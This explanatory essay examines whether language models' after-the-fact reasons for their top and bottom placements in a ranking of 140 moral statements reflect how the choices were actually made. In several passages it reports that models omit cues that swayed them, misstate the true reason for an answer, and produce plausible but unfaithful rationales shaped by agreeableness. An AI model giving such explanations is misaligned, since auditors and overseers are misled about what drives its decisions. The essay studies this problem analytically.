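# Reasons Given After a Ranking: What Language Models' Explanations of Their Highest and Lowest Choices Can and Cannot Show

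## What it means for an explanation of a choice to be faithful

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rank a list of options and give reasons for the ranking. Researchers use both abilities to study what a model favours and why. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to rank 140 moral statements by priority, then to give brief reasons for the statements they placed at the very top and bottom. These reasons are *rationales*, short pieces of free text in which a person or a model gives a reason for a choice or a placement.

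In an invented example using two statements from their list, a model ranks first the statement that a good society does not leave vulnerable people to suffer alone, and last the statement that wanting a higher status than others is natural and acceptable within fair rules. When a researcher asks why, the model answers that protecting people who cannot protect themselves comes before every other duty, and that the pursuit of status sets people against one another. Both answers make sense, and most readers would take them for a report of how the model arrived at its order. That may be correct, but the answers would read the same if the model had arrived at its order in some other way.

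*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes how a language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. The model processes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Only the text changes between runs, while the network stays the same. The model produces a ranking this way, one statement after another. It produces a reason requested afterwards in the same way, except that the text now includes the finished ranking and a question about it. Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) concludes that the explanation is an output like any other, produced by running the model again. Nothing in the procedure makes the model use the computation that produced the ranking. But this argument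 alone doesn't support the "cannot" in Sarkar's title, because the same network wrote both texts, and whatever led it to put vulnerable people first may also shape what it writes about them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to distinguish two qualities of an explanation. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a reader. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what produced the choice. Both terms were already in use, but Jacovi and Goldberg found that many authors conflated the two qualities or didn't say which one they were measuring.

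The model in the invented case might tend to favour statements near the start of a list, and the statement about vulnerable people might have been second in the list it received. Shuffling the list would then put a different statement first in the ranking. The rationale about protecting people who cannot protect themselves would still be convincing, but it would be wrong as an account of the placement because it omits the effect of the statement's position. If the model had written that it chose the statement because it was second in the list, the explanation would have been faithful, though most readers would have found it absurd. Models do omit cues that have swayed them, and *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* cites evidence that they can systematically misstate the true reason for an answer.

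Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model may get an answer wrong and still give a faithful explanation, one that accurately describes the reasoning behind the answer. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against judging faithfulness by the answers or explanations that people think are correct. Such a test rewards a model for reasoning as people believe it should.

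Training can make a system's explanations plausible without making them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component that writes explanations, which developers train on explanations written by people. The component learns to write similar explanations, but the training never compares them with what the rest of the system did. Current language models have no such component, but they are under a similar pressure. Developers optimise them to give coherent and helpful answers, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, and the models also tend to agree with the people they talk to. Both make models more likely to give explanations that readers accept.

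An unfaithful explanation is most clearly dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here; an unconvincing one would at least have put the judge on guard.

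Neither the judge nor anyone else can check faithfulness by reading an explanation carefully. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process, they would already understand the process and would not need the explanation. Ratings by human readers, even experts, therefore measure plausibility. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that researchers have no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy and its assumptions.

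Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it loses something, and a determined critic can always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kinds of input. This seems plainly right for a couple of sentences explaining a ranking of 140 statements. Such a rationale will leave out almost everything, so it should be judged by whether it leaves out something that would have changed the placement.

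### Reasons after the choice and reasoning before it

A *post-hoc rationale* is an explanation given after a choice is final, by the same person or model that made the choice, so an explanation by a second model does not count. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction based on how an explanation is produced. In a self-explanation, a model answers a question and then explains its own answer. The paper uses a separate category for explanations written by a model that is given both the question and its answer, even if the same model does both jobs.

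A little notation helps to show what the order of events changes. Let *x* be the prompt with the statements, *y* the ranking and *z* the rationale. In the scheme that Sun calls predict-then-explain, the model produces

*y* ∼ *p*(*y* | *x*), and then *z* ∼ *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*).

The first expression means that the ranking is a draw from the model's probabilities given the prompt. The second means that the rationale is a draw given the prompt and the ranking. Many models can also write out step-by-step working before they answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. With *r* for that working, the order becomes

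*r* ∼ *p*(*r* | *x*), and then *y* ∼ *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*).

Reasoning that a model writes before it chooses can affect the choice. A rationale written after the ranking cannot have caused it, so at best it correctly describes what did.

The probabilities *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*) exist for any ranking *y*, including one that the model would never have produced. A model that is given the reverse of its own order and asked to explain it can write reasons for that order too. Dhaini and colleagues used this ability to produce explanations that could serve as worked examples in prompts. Where a model had answered a question wrongly, they had it write an explanation for the correct answer instead. A fluent reason for a placement is therefore very weak evidence that the model had that reason when it made the placement.

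Reasoning written before a choice has an advantage over reasoning written afterwards only because it can affect the choice, and it may not. Sun warns that a coherent chain of reasoning may still rationalise an answer after the fact, which would happen if the network's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote the first step. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warned that when designers call a model interpretable by design, they are making a claim that has to be tested.

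### The other meaning of "post-hoc"

In much of the literature, the "post-hoc" in "post-hoc explanation" means after training, not after the model has made a choice. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, applies the term to methods that explain a model once it is trained, as opposed to models whose own architecture helps to provide an explanation.

The best-known methods of this sort are LIME and SHAP. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes them as altering the input, recording how the output changes, and estimating how important each input feature was. For a text, the result is typically a score for each word, and the model under study writes no reasons. In the case of the invented ranking, such a tool might delete words from the prompt one at a time and record whether the statement about vulnerable people lost its place.

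A single paper can use "post-hoc" in both senses. Dhaini and colleagues apply it to a model's explanation of its own answer, because the model writes the explanation after answering, and also to outside tools, which they call "traditional post-hoc feature attribution methods". A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the evidence. The tools' scores come from interventions on the input. They can mislead in their own ways, but they do not depend on the model's account of itself, whereas a rationale consists entirely of that account. From here on, "post-hoc" refers only to reasons that the model itself gives after choosing.

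### What a rationale might be evidence of

Philosophers have long studied a version of this problem in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that favour an action from reasons that move someone to do it, and gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the government may have acted to profit those members who had invested in a low-sugar drinks firm. The health benefit would then still be a good reason for the tax, but it wouldn't be why the government acted. The entry also describes a third kind of reason, which explains an action. Othello is moved to kill Desdemona by her infidelity, which never happened, so the killing is explained by the fact that he believes she was unfaithful. The fact that explains an action therefore need not be the one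 the agent would cite.

Writers on AI make much the same distinction. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), on systems that answer questions about images, calls accounts of a model's mechanism "introspective" and distinguishes them from justifications, which offer supporting evidence.

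The difference is easy to miss in ordinary English, because people use "why" to ask for either. Miller borrows an illustration from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets and ball bearings are both spherical, but only ball bearings are spherical *for* something, so "why?" means "how come?" with planets and "what for?" with ball bearings. Similarly, someone who asks "Why did you put this statement first?" may want the history of the placement or a defence of it. Moral statements add to the confusion, because there may also be a true answer about the statement itself. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes normative explanations as true answers to questions about why an act or a fact has the moral standing it has. "Because it protects the vulnerable" could be a correct answer of that kind even if a coin toss had put the statement first.

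A rationale for a placement might then be evidence of

1. the process that produced the choice,
2. criteria that predict the model's further choices, or
3. the norms that the model cites in defence of the choice.

One rationale for a top-ranked statement is that protecting people who cannot protect themselves comes before every other duty. As evidence of process, this rationale implies that something about vulnerability raised the statement to first place, and that its position in the list did not. As evidence of criteria, it implies that the model will usually prefer the option that protects the vulnerable when given a new pair. As evidence of norms, it implies only that the model cites this principle, rather than efficiency or religious duty, when asked to defend the result. This last reading needs the least support, because the rationale is itself an example of the model citing the principle.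 It is also the closest to the view of Zheng and colleagues, who call their models' rationales "post-hoc surface justifications".

Norms are easily mistaken for criteria because reasons are general. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that someone who gives a reason for a decision typically provides a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. A broader rule has consequences for other cases, so a model's rationale seems to predict its other choices. How well it predicts them depends on whether the model follows the rule it cites. The government in the example could defend its tax on the grounds of children's health and then subsidise sweets.

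Criteria that predict a model's choices do not reveal the process behind them either. Suppose two models rank moral statements almost identically, but one responds to whether a statement protects vulnerable people and the other to words such as "suffer" and "harm" that occur in the same statements. A rationale about protection predicts both models' choices about equally well, but it is faithful to at most one of them. Ruling out such cases requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They list it as an assumption behind existing tests but do not endorse it. Some papers use "faithfulness" to mean predictive value. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, supports its claim by showing that explanations help observers predict what a model will do. That result is useful, but it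 concerns the model's criteria rather than its process.

Jacovi and Goldberg also invent a case in which an explanation is useful but has no connection to how the model decides. A tool is supposed to highlight the input words that mattered to the model. Instead, it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

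A true account of how a model produced a ranking may predict very little. A model can sample each word of a ranking at random, so if two statements were nearly tied for first place, chance may have decided between them. "It was close, and the draw went this way" would then be a faithful explanation, but it wouldn't help predict the next ranking or justify this one.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people who use a model to help with a decision should treat its explanations as arguments to examine, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. This works well when an explanation is used as evidence of norms, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on what produced it. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible only if the need for faithfulness depends on what the reader is deciding. A reader considering whether the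 protection of vulnerable people deserves first place can weigh the model's argument on its merits, but one deciding whether to let the model make such choices unsupervised needs to know what drives them, which the quality of the argument doesn't establish.

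## How reasons for the highest and lowest placements are collected

Zheng and colleagues adapted their procedure from Q methodology, a method for studying people's viewpoints that the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935. Researchers collect statements of opinion and ask each participant to arrange them in columns, usually from "most disagree" to "most agree". The finished arrangement is a *Q-sort*. A *forced distribution* fixes how many statements each column holds, with the most in the middle and the fewest at either end. Once the "most agree" column is full, a participant can add a statement to it only by moving another out, whereas on an ordinary questionnaire they could agree strongly with every item.

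Brown's *A Primer on Q Methodology* (1993) explains that participants first read all the statements and sort them into those they agree with, those they disagree with, and the rest. Then they spread the three piles across the grid. In *Extending life for people with a terminal illness*, a study of public attitudes, respondents chose two statements for the +5 column, three for +4 and five for +3. They did the same from the other end, so they deliberately picked the statements at both ends. They filled the middle last, partly with the statements that were left.

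### Grouping people by their sorts

Researchers usually apply factor analysis to a questionnaire to find questions that people answer in similar ways. Stephenson applied it to the people instead, to find participants who sort the statements in similar ways. The first step is to correlate every sort with every other. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the column scores that two people give to statement *i* on the same grid, centred on zero, the correlation is

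*r* = 1 − Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / (Σ*aᵢ*² + Σ*bᵢ*²).

The correlation *r* is 1 for identical sorts and −1 for mirror-image sorts. To illustrate, Brown sorted 20 statements about Q methodology twice, once from a personal point of view and once as a colleague with different opinions might have. The squared differences add up to 220 and the squared scores to 132, so *r* is 1 − 220/132, or about −0.67. Statements embraced in one sort tended to be rejected in the other.

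Researchers then use factor analysis to find groups of sorts that correlate highly with one another. They interpret each group, called a *factor*, as a shared viewpoint. To describe the viewpoint, they combine the group's sorts into a composite sort, giving more weight to those that fit the factor best. A sort that correlates with the factor at *f* gets the weight *f*/(1 − *f*²), so a correlation of 0.93 gives a weight of 6.9 and one of 0.72 gives a weight of 1.5. The statements with the highest weighted totals go in the top column of the composite, the next highest in the next column, and so on.

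A few dozen participants are enough, because the aim is to find out which viewpoints exist. The method can't show how common each one is, as Alderson, Foy and Bryant point out in *Using Q-methodology to guide the implementation of new healthcare policies* (2018).

It also can't show what the sorters took a statement to mean. *Lessons Learned* (Albright, Christofferson and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of what adolescents value in their friends. The study found three viewpoints, and "Provides me with constructive criticism" was well below the middle in all of them, at −3, −4 and −2. The researchers interpreted each placement differently. For one group, criticism got in the way of being oneself; for another, it was not what a positive friend does; for the last, it was a sign of a shallower relationship. The researchers had not interviewed the adolescents afterwards, so they inferred these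 meanings from the rest of each composite. All three interpretations are plausible, but it would have been better to ask the adolescents what they meant.

### The interview after sorting

Brown recommends interviewing participants after the sort whenever possible, so that they can elaborate on their views. The interviewer should begin with the statements at the two ends, because the participant has just shown that these matter most. Statements at zero can also be revealing, because they are the ones that matter little to the participant.

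Researchers also concentrate on the ends because there are usually too many statements to discuss one by one with a participant who has just finished sorting them. Churruca, Ludlow and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of Q-methodology in healthcare research*, examined 289 studies and found a median of 42 statements. In 165 of the studies, researchers interviewed participants after the sort, put extra questions to them or invited comments, and they asked particularly about the extremes. But Churruca and colleagues consider the whole arrangement more important for interpreting a viewpoint than a few items at either end, so reasons for the extremes cover only part of what a researcher has to interpret.

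*Interviewed, but When and How?* (Karimzadeh, Saedi and Amini Farsani, 2025) reviewed 55 Q studies in applied linguistics. Researchers held interviews straight after sorting in 25 of them and after the factor analysis in 31. Four studies did both and three did neither. The timing affects who gets to explain their choices. Straight after the sort, nobody yet knows which participants will best represent a viewpoint, and in 13 of the 25 studies the researchers questioned everyone. After the factor analysis, they could choose the people whose sorts fitted the factors best, as they did in 20 of the 31. Most of the interviews at either stage included questions about the statements in the outer columns.

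Published accounts of these interviews give few details. Karimzadeh and colleagues could not tell how structured the interview had been in 19 of the 25 earlier rounds and 18 of the 31 later ones, and very few papers printed the questions. *Methodological choices in applications of Q methodology* (2023) reviewed 613 articles from many disciplines and found that many reported their methods unclearly or left out methodological choices.

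In a study of veterinarians, *Reconciling the business-care paradox*, Yu and Sun (2026) had 30 employees of private clinics in southeastern China sort 42 statements about the conflict between caring for animals and running a business. Interviews of 15 to 25 minutes followed, covering the extreme placements and any statements that had been hard to place. Eight of the sorts defined one of the three viewpoints, which combined strong agreement that veterinary medicine is a business with strong rejection of guilt over treatment that clients could not afford. In the interviews, one of these eight participants spoke of equipment loans and staff salaries, and another said that a clinic that closes helps no animals. Without these explanations, the placements could be read as indifference. Yu and Sun quote both participants in describing the viewpoint, which they call the pragmatic service provider.

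They did not test whether thinking about loans had led that veterinarian to place the statement where it was, and their conclusions don't require it. The correlations between sorts established that there was a group, and the interviews helped them understand and name it. To guard against reading too much into the material, the second author interpreted it without seeing the first author's interpretation, and the two then settled their differences. But this checks how researchers read the reasons, and it would work just as well if the veterinarians had been wrong about why they sorted as they did. Churruca and colleagues note that some healthcare studies come closer to the process by having participants think aloud during the sort. This differs from asking for reasons at the end.

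### From a ranking to sixteen requests

Zheng and colleagues gave their 140 moral statements to 35 people and the 12 models. The median number of statements in the healthcare studies was less than a third of that. They asked both groups the same question: "As a general moral principle, to what extent is this statement worth prioritizing?" They also gave both groups the same definitions of nine columns, from +4 down to −4.

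The people filled the columns themselves, on a web page that would not accept a sort until every column held the right number of statements. The models never placed anything in a column. Each had to return a strict ranking, a list of the 140 statement codes from highest to lowest priority with no ties. A program checked that the list had 140 entries, that none appeared twice, that each was a real code and that none was missing. The researchers left runs that failed out of the quantitative analysis. For the rest, a fixed rule cut the list into columns:

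| Column | Statements in the column | Ranks in a model's list |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | 8 | 1–8 |
| +3 | 12 | 9–20 |
| +2 | 16 | 21–36 |
| +1 | 20 | 37–56 |
| 0 | 28 | 57–84 |
| −1 | 20 | 85–104 |
| −2 | 16 | 105–120 |
| −3 | 12 | 121–132 |
| −4 | 8 | 133–140 |

The researchers waited until after this step to ask the model for brief reasons for its *extreme placements*, the eight statements at +4 and the eight at −4.

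Suppose a model puts the statement about wanting a higher status than others at rank 133. The rule assigns it to −4, so the model must explain the placement. At rank 132, the statement would have gone to −3 and the model would not have had to explain it. The model may have had little or no preference between the two positions. The statements at ranks 133 and 140 receive the same score and the same request for an explanation, although the model put six others between them.

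Cutting the ranking into columns makes little difference to the scores. When Zheng and colleagues compared models with people using the raw ranks instead, the 17 combinations of model and settings they could score came out in much the same order, with correlations of about 0.85 on both measures. But the cutting rule is the only thing that determines which 16 of the 140 statements get a reason.

### How the human and model protocols differ

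Zheng and colleagues call their protocol symmetric, which fairly describes the statements, the question and the column sizes but not the explanations.

When a person put a statement in the +4 or −4 column, the web page displayed a field for an explanation of one or two sentences, and the person had to complete all 16 fields before submitting the sort. The published description does not suggest that a statement was locked in place once its field appeared. Someone who struggled to justify a statement at −4 could presumably have swapped it with one at −3, where no explanation was needed, so having to give a reason may have changed the sort. Other researchers have separated sorting from explaining. In *Identifying Player Types to Tailor Game-Based Learning Design to Learners*, for example, participants finished an online sort before they saw any questions about the statements at either end.

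A model had no such opportunity because its ranking was final before it was asked for reasons. All of the models' reasons are therefore post-hoc rationales, while some of the people's may not be. People also explained a column they had chosen, whereas models explained one the rule had assigned to them. If the models' reasons differed from the people's, for instance by being more uniform or more confident, the procedure could be part of the cause.

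The human reasons are not a gold standard either. The median participant spent 44 minutes on the whole task, which is about 19 seconds per statement even if the 16 explanations took no time. The explanations are hurried notes compared with Yu and Sun's interviews, in which a researcher could ask a veterinarian to say more.

Zheng and colleagues don't print the request for reasons or say whether a model received it in the same conversation as the ranking task or in a new one. In a new conversation, the model would have no information about its earlier ranking beyond what the request included. Karimzadeh and colleagues found that unprinted questions are common in Q studies, but human participants at least remember doing the sort.

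### What the researchers did with the reasons

Each model completed ten *replicates* (repeated runs under the same settings) at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The models therefore produced 12 × 2 × 10 = 240 sorts and, at 16 reasons each, up to 3,840 rationales. The 35 people wrote 560. The models' total is larger partly because many of their rationales explain the same placement again. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, produced practically the same order in all ten replicates at a given temperature.

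The only automatic check on these texts flags a run if any of its 16 reasons is missing or empty. It was meant just to ensure that there is text to read, so it would pass a single word, a reason attached to the wrong statement, or a reason that argued for the top column when the statement was in the bottom one.

Zheng and colleagues store the reasons separately from the 140 column scores and use them only to help interpret the factors and to audit how people and models justify their highest and lowest priorities. The factors come from the human sorts alone, so the people's reasons are better suited to interpreting them, and the models' reasons are useful mainly for the audit. The researchers state that they do not treat model rationales "as faithful traces of internal decision processes". Consistent with this, none of the 3,840 texts affects the alignment scores.

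The paper includes none of the reasons that people or models gave, and no analysis of them. This is a loss even for the human results. The largest of the three human viewpoints, defined by 22 of the 35 sorts, is called Empathic Protection. Yet the lowest column of its composite includes the statements that a society that tolerates high levels of homelessness and hunger is failing morally, and that protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society. It is surprising that such a group would put these last, and interviews after sorting are supposed to resolve such puzzles. Anyone who put those statements at −4 had to write down why, though some of the 22 may not have put them there, because a composite can place a statement lower than several of its members did. The researchers say that they chose the viewpoints' names once experts had reviewed the composites and the statements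 at either end, and they quote no participant in support.

The human texts might identify the people who wrote them, which is a good reason to withhold them, but that reason doesn't apply to the models' texts. Zheng and colleagues have kept the raw requests and responses from every model run. An auditor could check the models' rationales but would have to start from those files, because the published paper doesn't include any rationales.

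## How a forced top and bottom shape the reasons

An auditor who opened those files would find, for every run, eight reasons for placements in a column called "Extremely unacceptable". Zheng and colleagues gave the −4 column this label for both people and models, and reserved it for principles "you find most harmful, morally troubling, or dangerous". But they asked how far each statement is worth prioritizing, and a principle can be a low priority without being harmful. Returning library books on time is a good rule, but almost nobody would rank it above keeping children safe.

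The column labels switch from importance to wrongness partway down the scale. Columns +4 to +1 run from "extremely important" to "slightly important", 0 is neutral or mixed, and −1 and −2 are slightly and moderately unimportant. Column −3 is labeled "Clearly wrong". It has 12 places and the column below it has eight, so every sorter must label 20 of the 140 statements wrong or worse. A total of 56 statements must go in the negative columns.

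Most people would accept most of these statements, such as that rules should apply equally to everyone and that people should not steal. People are most likely to object to eight statements about ambition, status and reward, which Zheng and colleagues class as self-enhancement. One of these is that people who take bold risks to build successful businesses deserve special moral credit. Someone who disliked all eight could fill the −4 column with them, but would still have to label 12 other statements clearly wrong. Only 84 of the 140 places are neutral or better, so someone who endorsed 120 statements would have to put at least 36 of them in negative columns.

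### A low priority or a harmful principle

Together, the three composite sorts that summarise the human viewpoints have 24 places at −4, and self-enhancement statements fill only five of them. The rest include the statements that people should not destroy others' property out of anger or revenge, and that it is important to protect people from physical harm even at some personal sacrifice. Whole groups of participants are unlikely to have found these principles dangerous.

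The statement "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society" is at −4 in the Empathic Protection composite, 0 in Civic Decency and −3 in Liberty & Accountability. Hostility to civil liberties is a poor explanation for the −4, because that composite also has a statement about protecting freedom of expression, even for unpopular opinions, at +3 and one about respecting a person's right to say no at +4. Perhaps the participants objected to the words "core" or "any", sorted in a hurry, or cared more about other things. The composite may also exaggerate the group's view, because if half the group put a statement at −4 and the other half at 0, its average of −2 could be low enough to put it in the lowest column.

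Now suppose that a model ranks the civil liberties statement among its last eight. It might explain that civil liberties matter, but that this was the least urgent of many good principles. Or it might argue that the principle is harmful, because it lets individuals put their own freedom above the safety of others. (Both reasons are invented.)

An auditor who believed the "least urgent" rationale would expect the model to defend civil liberties whenever nothing more pressing was at stake, and so to object to a bill that banned peaceful demonstrations for no particular reason. One who believed the "harmful" rationale would expect it to welcome the bill, or at least not to mind. The ranking is consistent with both predictions, because it records only that the model put at least 132 other statements higher.

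The column label may produce the "harmful" rationale. If the request for reasons repeats the label, the model has to explain why it finds a principle extremely unacceptable, and the most coherent continuation is a case against the principle. In the notation *p*(*z* | *x*, *y*), the label is part of the prompt *x*, so changing it can change the rationale *z* while the ranking *y* stays the same. An auditor could check this by keeping the ranking fixed and asking for reasons again with the column renamed "lowest priority". If the talk of harm disappeared, the label would be the likely source.

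The "least urgent" rationale could also be unfaithful, since a model trained to be agreeable may speak well of civil liberties regardless of its ranking or the reasons for it. But the model claims much less in this rationale, and the ranking supports what it says about the statement's standing.

At the top of the grid, the label and the question agree, so this confusion doesn't arise, but reasons for top placements tend to fit too many statements. Zheng and colleagues tagged each of the 140 statements with the moral concerns it expresses, and 75 have the tag for fairness and 71 the tag for care. In the Empathic Protection composite, five of the eight statements at +4 have the fairness tag, and so do seven of the eight at −4. "It promotes fairness" would therefore be true of most statements in both columns. Only eight statements can be at +4, so a reason explains a placement there only if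 it also explains why some other good principle was left out.

### Forced and free distributions

Q methodologists have argued since at least the 1950s about whether to fix the number of statements in each column. Supporters of a forced distribution say it makes people choose between statements they would otherwise rate alike, and that everyone chooses under the same limits. Zheng and colleagues rely on this when they compare people with models. In 1956, Livson and Nichols went further and recommended putting the same number of statements in every column, so that sorters would draw as many distinctions as possible. Brown later remarked that nobody, including Livson and Nichols, seemed to have followed this advice.

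The case for a free distribution is that the shape of a sort carries information. In *The Forced-Free Distinction in Q Technique*, Cottle and McKeown (1980) cite research by Sherif and Sherif in which people who were more personally involved in an issue used fewer categories to judge it. A forced grid hides this difference because everyone must put the same number of items in each column. Cottle and McKeown suggest that people whose sorts depart from the usual bell shape may be among the most interesting to study.

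Brown argued in 1971 that the shape of the distribution makes no difference to the factors. He took one hypothetical sort and rearranged it into several shapes, keeping the statements in the same order as far as possible. All the versions loaded at 0.93 or above on a single factor, where a loading is a sort's correlation with the factor. Cottle and McKeown repeated the exercise with 45 statements and more extreme shapes, some of which left columns empty. Their reshaped versions all loaded at 0.909 or above, and only a sort in random order fell outside the factor.

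The result holds for factors but not for reasons. If researchers asked for a reason for every statement in the two end columns, the number of reasons would depend entirely on the shape:

| Shape of the sort | Statements at −4 | Statements at +4 | Reasons required | Loading on the shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.959 |
| Equal columns | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.975 |
| Most statements near the ends | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0.985 |
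| End columns empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.965 |
| All statements at the ends | 23 | 22 | 45 | 0.915 |

Brown came to call the dispute a "non-issue", and he seems largely right for researchers who only want to find shared viewpoints. Even for them, the exercise could not show whether quotas change the order people settle on, because it started from an order that was already settled. Kampen and Tamás (2014), in *Overly ambitious*, complain more broadly that Q methodology does not adequately account for threats to the validity of its claims. That complaint seems to apply especially to interpretations based on what people write about statements they had to put last.

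A free sort would be easy to add to a study of models. A researcher could ask a model to list any of the 140 statements that are unacceptable, with no quota. If the model listed none, any rationale in which it called one of them dangerous would be suspect.

### Whether there is a stable ranking to explain

Each set of 16 reasons comes from one run, and another run may produce a different order, so the reasons may explain choices the model would not repeat. Zheng and colleagues measured how consistent the runs were by correlating the column scores from each model's ten replicates. At temperature 0, the average correlation was 0.473 for GPT-5.1, the lowest of the 12 models, and 1.000 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. At temperature 0.7, it was 0.478 for GPT-5.1 and still 1.000 for the two Qwen3 models.

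A correlation of 0.473 between two runs means that a statement typically shifts by 2.2 columns (root-mean-square), compared with 3.0 for two unrelated sorts. The squared scores of a single sort on this grid add up to 640, so the squared differences between two runs total about (1 − 0.473) × 1,280 ≈ 675, or 4.8 per statement, and the square root of 4.8 is 2.2. A statement that GPT-5.1 calls extremely unacceptable in one run could easily land in a milder column in the next, where it would need no reason.

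Some of this movement may happen because the model must give a strict order even if it treats dozens of good principles as roughly equal.

Rewording the prompt made a bigger difference. Zheng and colleagues tested this only with GPT-5.1, running each wording three times. The average rankings correlated across wordings at 0.099 at temperature 0 and 0.302 at temperature 0.7. Averages of three runs are noisy, so they would not match perfectly even if the wording had no effect. Single runs at temperature 0 had a rank correlation of 0.484, from which a standard formula gives an expected correlation between averages of 3 × 0.484 / (1 + 2 × 0.484) ≈ 0.74. The observed 0.099 is so far below this that noise between runs is unlikely to explain the whole gap. At least for this model, reasons collected under different wordings may be about largely different top and bottom choices.

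Questions about abstract values may be particularly sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of a 40-item values questionnaire and found that models' scores varied by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. Sorting general moral principles is more like answering the questionnaire than making a decision in a concrete scenario.

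The ranking format can also hide inconsistency. A model might judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, in which case no ranking represents its choices. A list of 140 codes can't contain such a cycle, so it looks like a ranking even if the model's choices between pairs would have been inconsistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) described two moral violations at a time to five models and used each model's answer probabilities to see which violation it judged worse. The pairs formed 60 sets, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation for each model. The models' choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets, but a model followed that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight. Reversing which violation came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of departures from it, in 26 of 30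 comparisons.

The ends of these rankings varied less than the middle, which gives some support for asking about extremes. Physical harm was the worst or second-worst violation in 28 of the 36 rankings. But in four of the rankings from reversed pairs it was the least bad, and it is hard to see a moral reason for that.

Averaging makes the problem harder to notice. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to share a similar hierarchy, with physical harm first and disloyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. An auditor who averages replicates and then reads the rationales could mistakenly match the reasons to an order that the model never produced.

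### Why perfect repetition is weak evidence

Under the prompt that Zheng and colleagues used, the two Qwen3 models do have one ranking to explain, but it may not reflect a considered priority. At temperature 0 the program takes the most probable token at every step, so a model that leans 51 to 49 towards one statement gives the same answer every time, just like one that leans 99 to 1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows how much information this can discard. The researchers had models score each text in a pair from 1 to 9. When they took only GPT-4o's most probable score for each text, 17% of the pairs in one test were tied. Averaging all the scores, weighted by probability, picked the text people preferred in 72% of those ties.

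Hidden near-ties can't explain the result at temperature 0.7, because the program samples at that setting and near-ties should sometimes go the other way. The two Qwen3 models must have given nearly all their probability to one option at nearly every step. But a model can do this even when its answer depends on something irrelevant. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked a smaller Qwen3 model pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders. For 17 of 18 pairs, the model gave nearly all its probability to one answer. Some of those answers flipped when Kang changed the order of the questions, and swapping the labels that stood for "yes" and "no" also affected the results.

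An irrelevant factor, such as the order of the list, could determine how a model ranks 140 statements. A model that copied the codes in the order it received them would pass every validity check, give the same ranking every time and leave the last eight statements at −4. It could then write a sensible reason for each of those eight placements. This is only a possibility. Zheng and colleagues report no sign of copying, but they don't say whether they shuffled the list. Their stored rankings could show whether it happened, because copying, or a weaker effect of position, would produce a correlation between a statement's rank and its place in the prompt.

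Some models copy the order they are given. Tang, Liu and colleagues (*Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation*, 2026) asked models to choose and rank ten of 30 short videos for each of 400 users. Two small recommendation models, which saw the videos only as short codes, returned the first ten in their original order for 42% and 21% of users. With written descriptions instead of codes, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Neither small model had been trained on this kind of task, and most of the copying followed empty or runaway reasoning. GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-3.6-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-5 never copied the list. Copying the whole order therefore seems unlikely in a strong general model, but more likely in one as small as Qwen3-8B.

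### How list order changes a ranking

The order of the input can affect a ranking without determining it. *ResRank* (2026), which describes a system for ranking search results, attributes this effect to the fact that most language models can use the items before a given item when processing it, but not those after it. The same item is therefore processed differently in different positions. Reversing the input lowered this system's average score by more than six points. Search engines partly avoid the problem because they supply lists already roughly sorted by relevance, but a list of moral statements has no such starting order.

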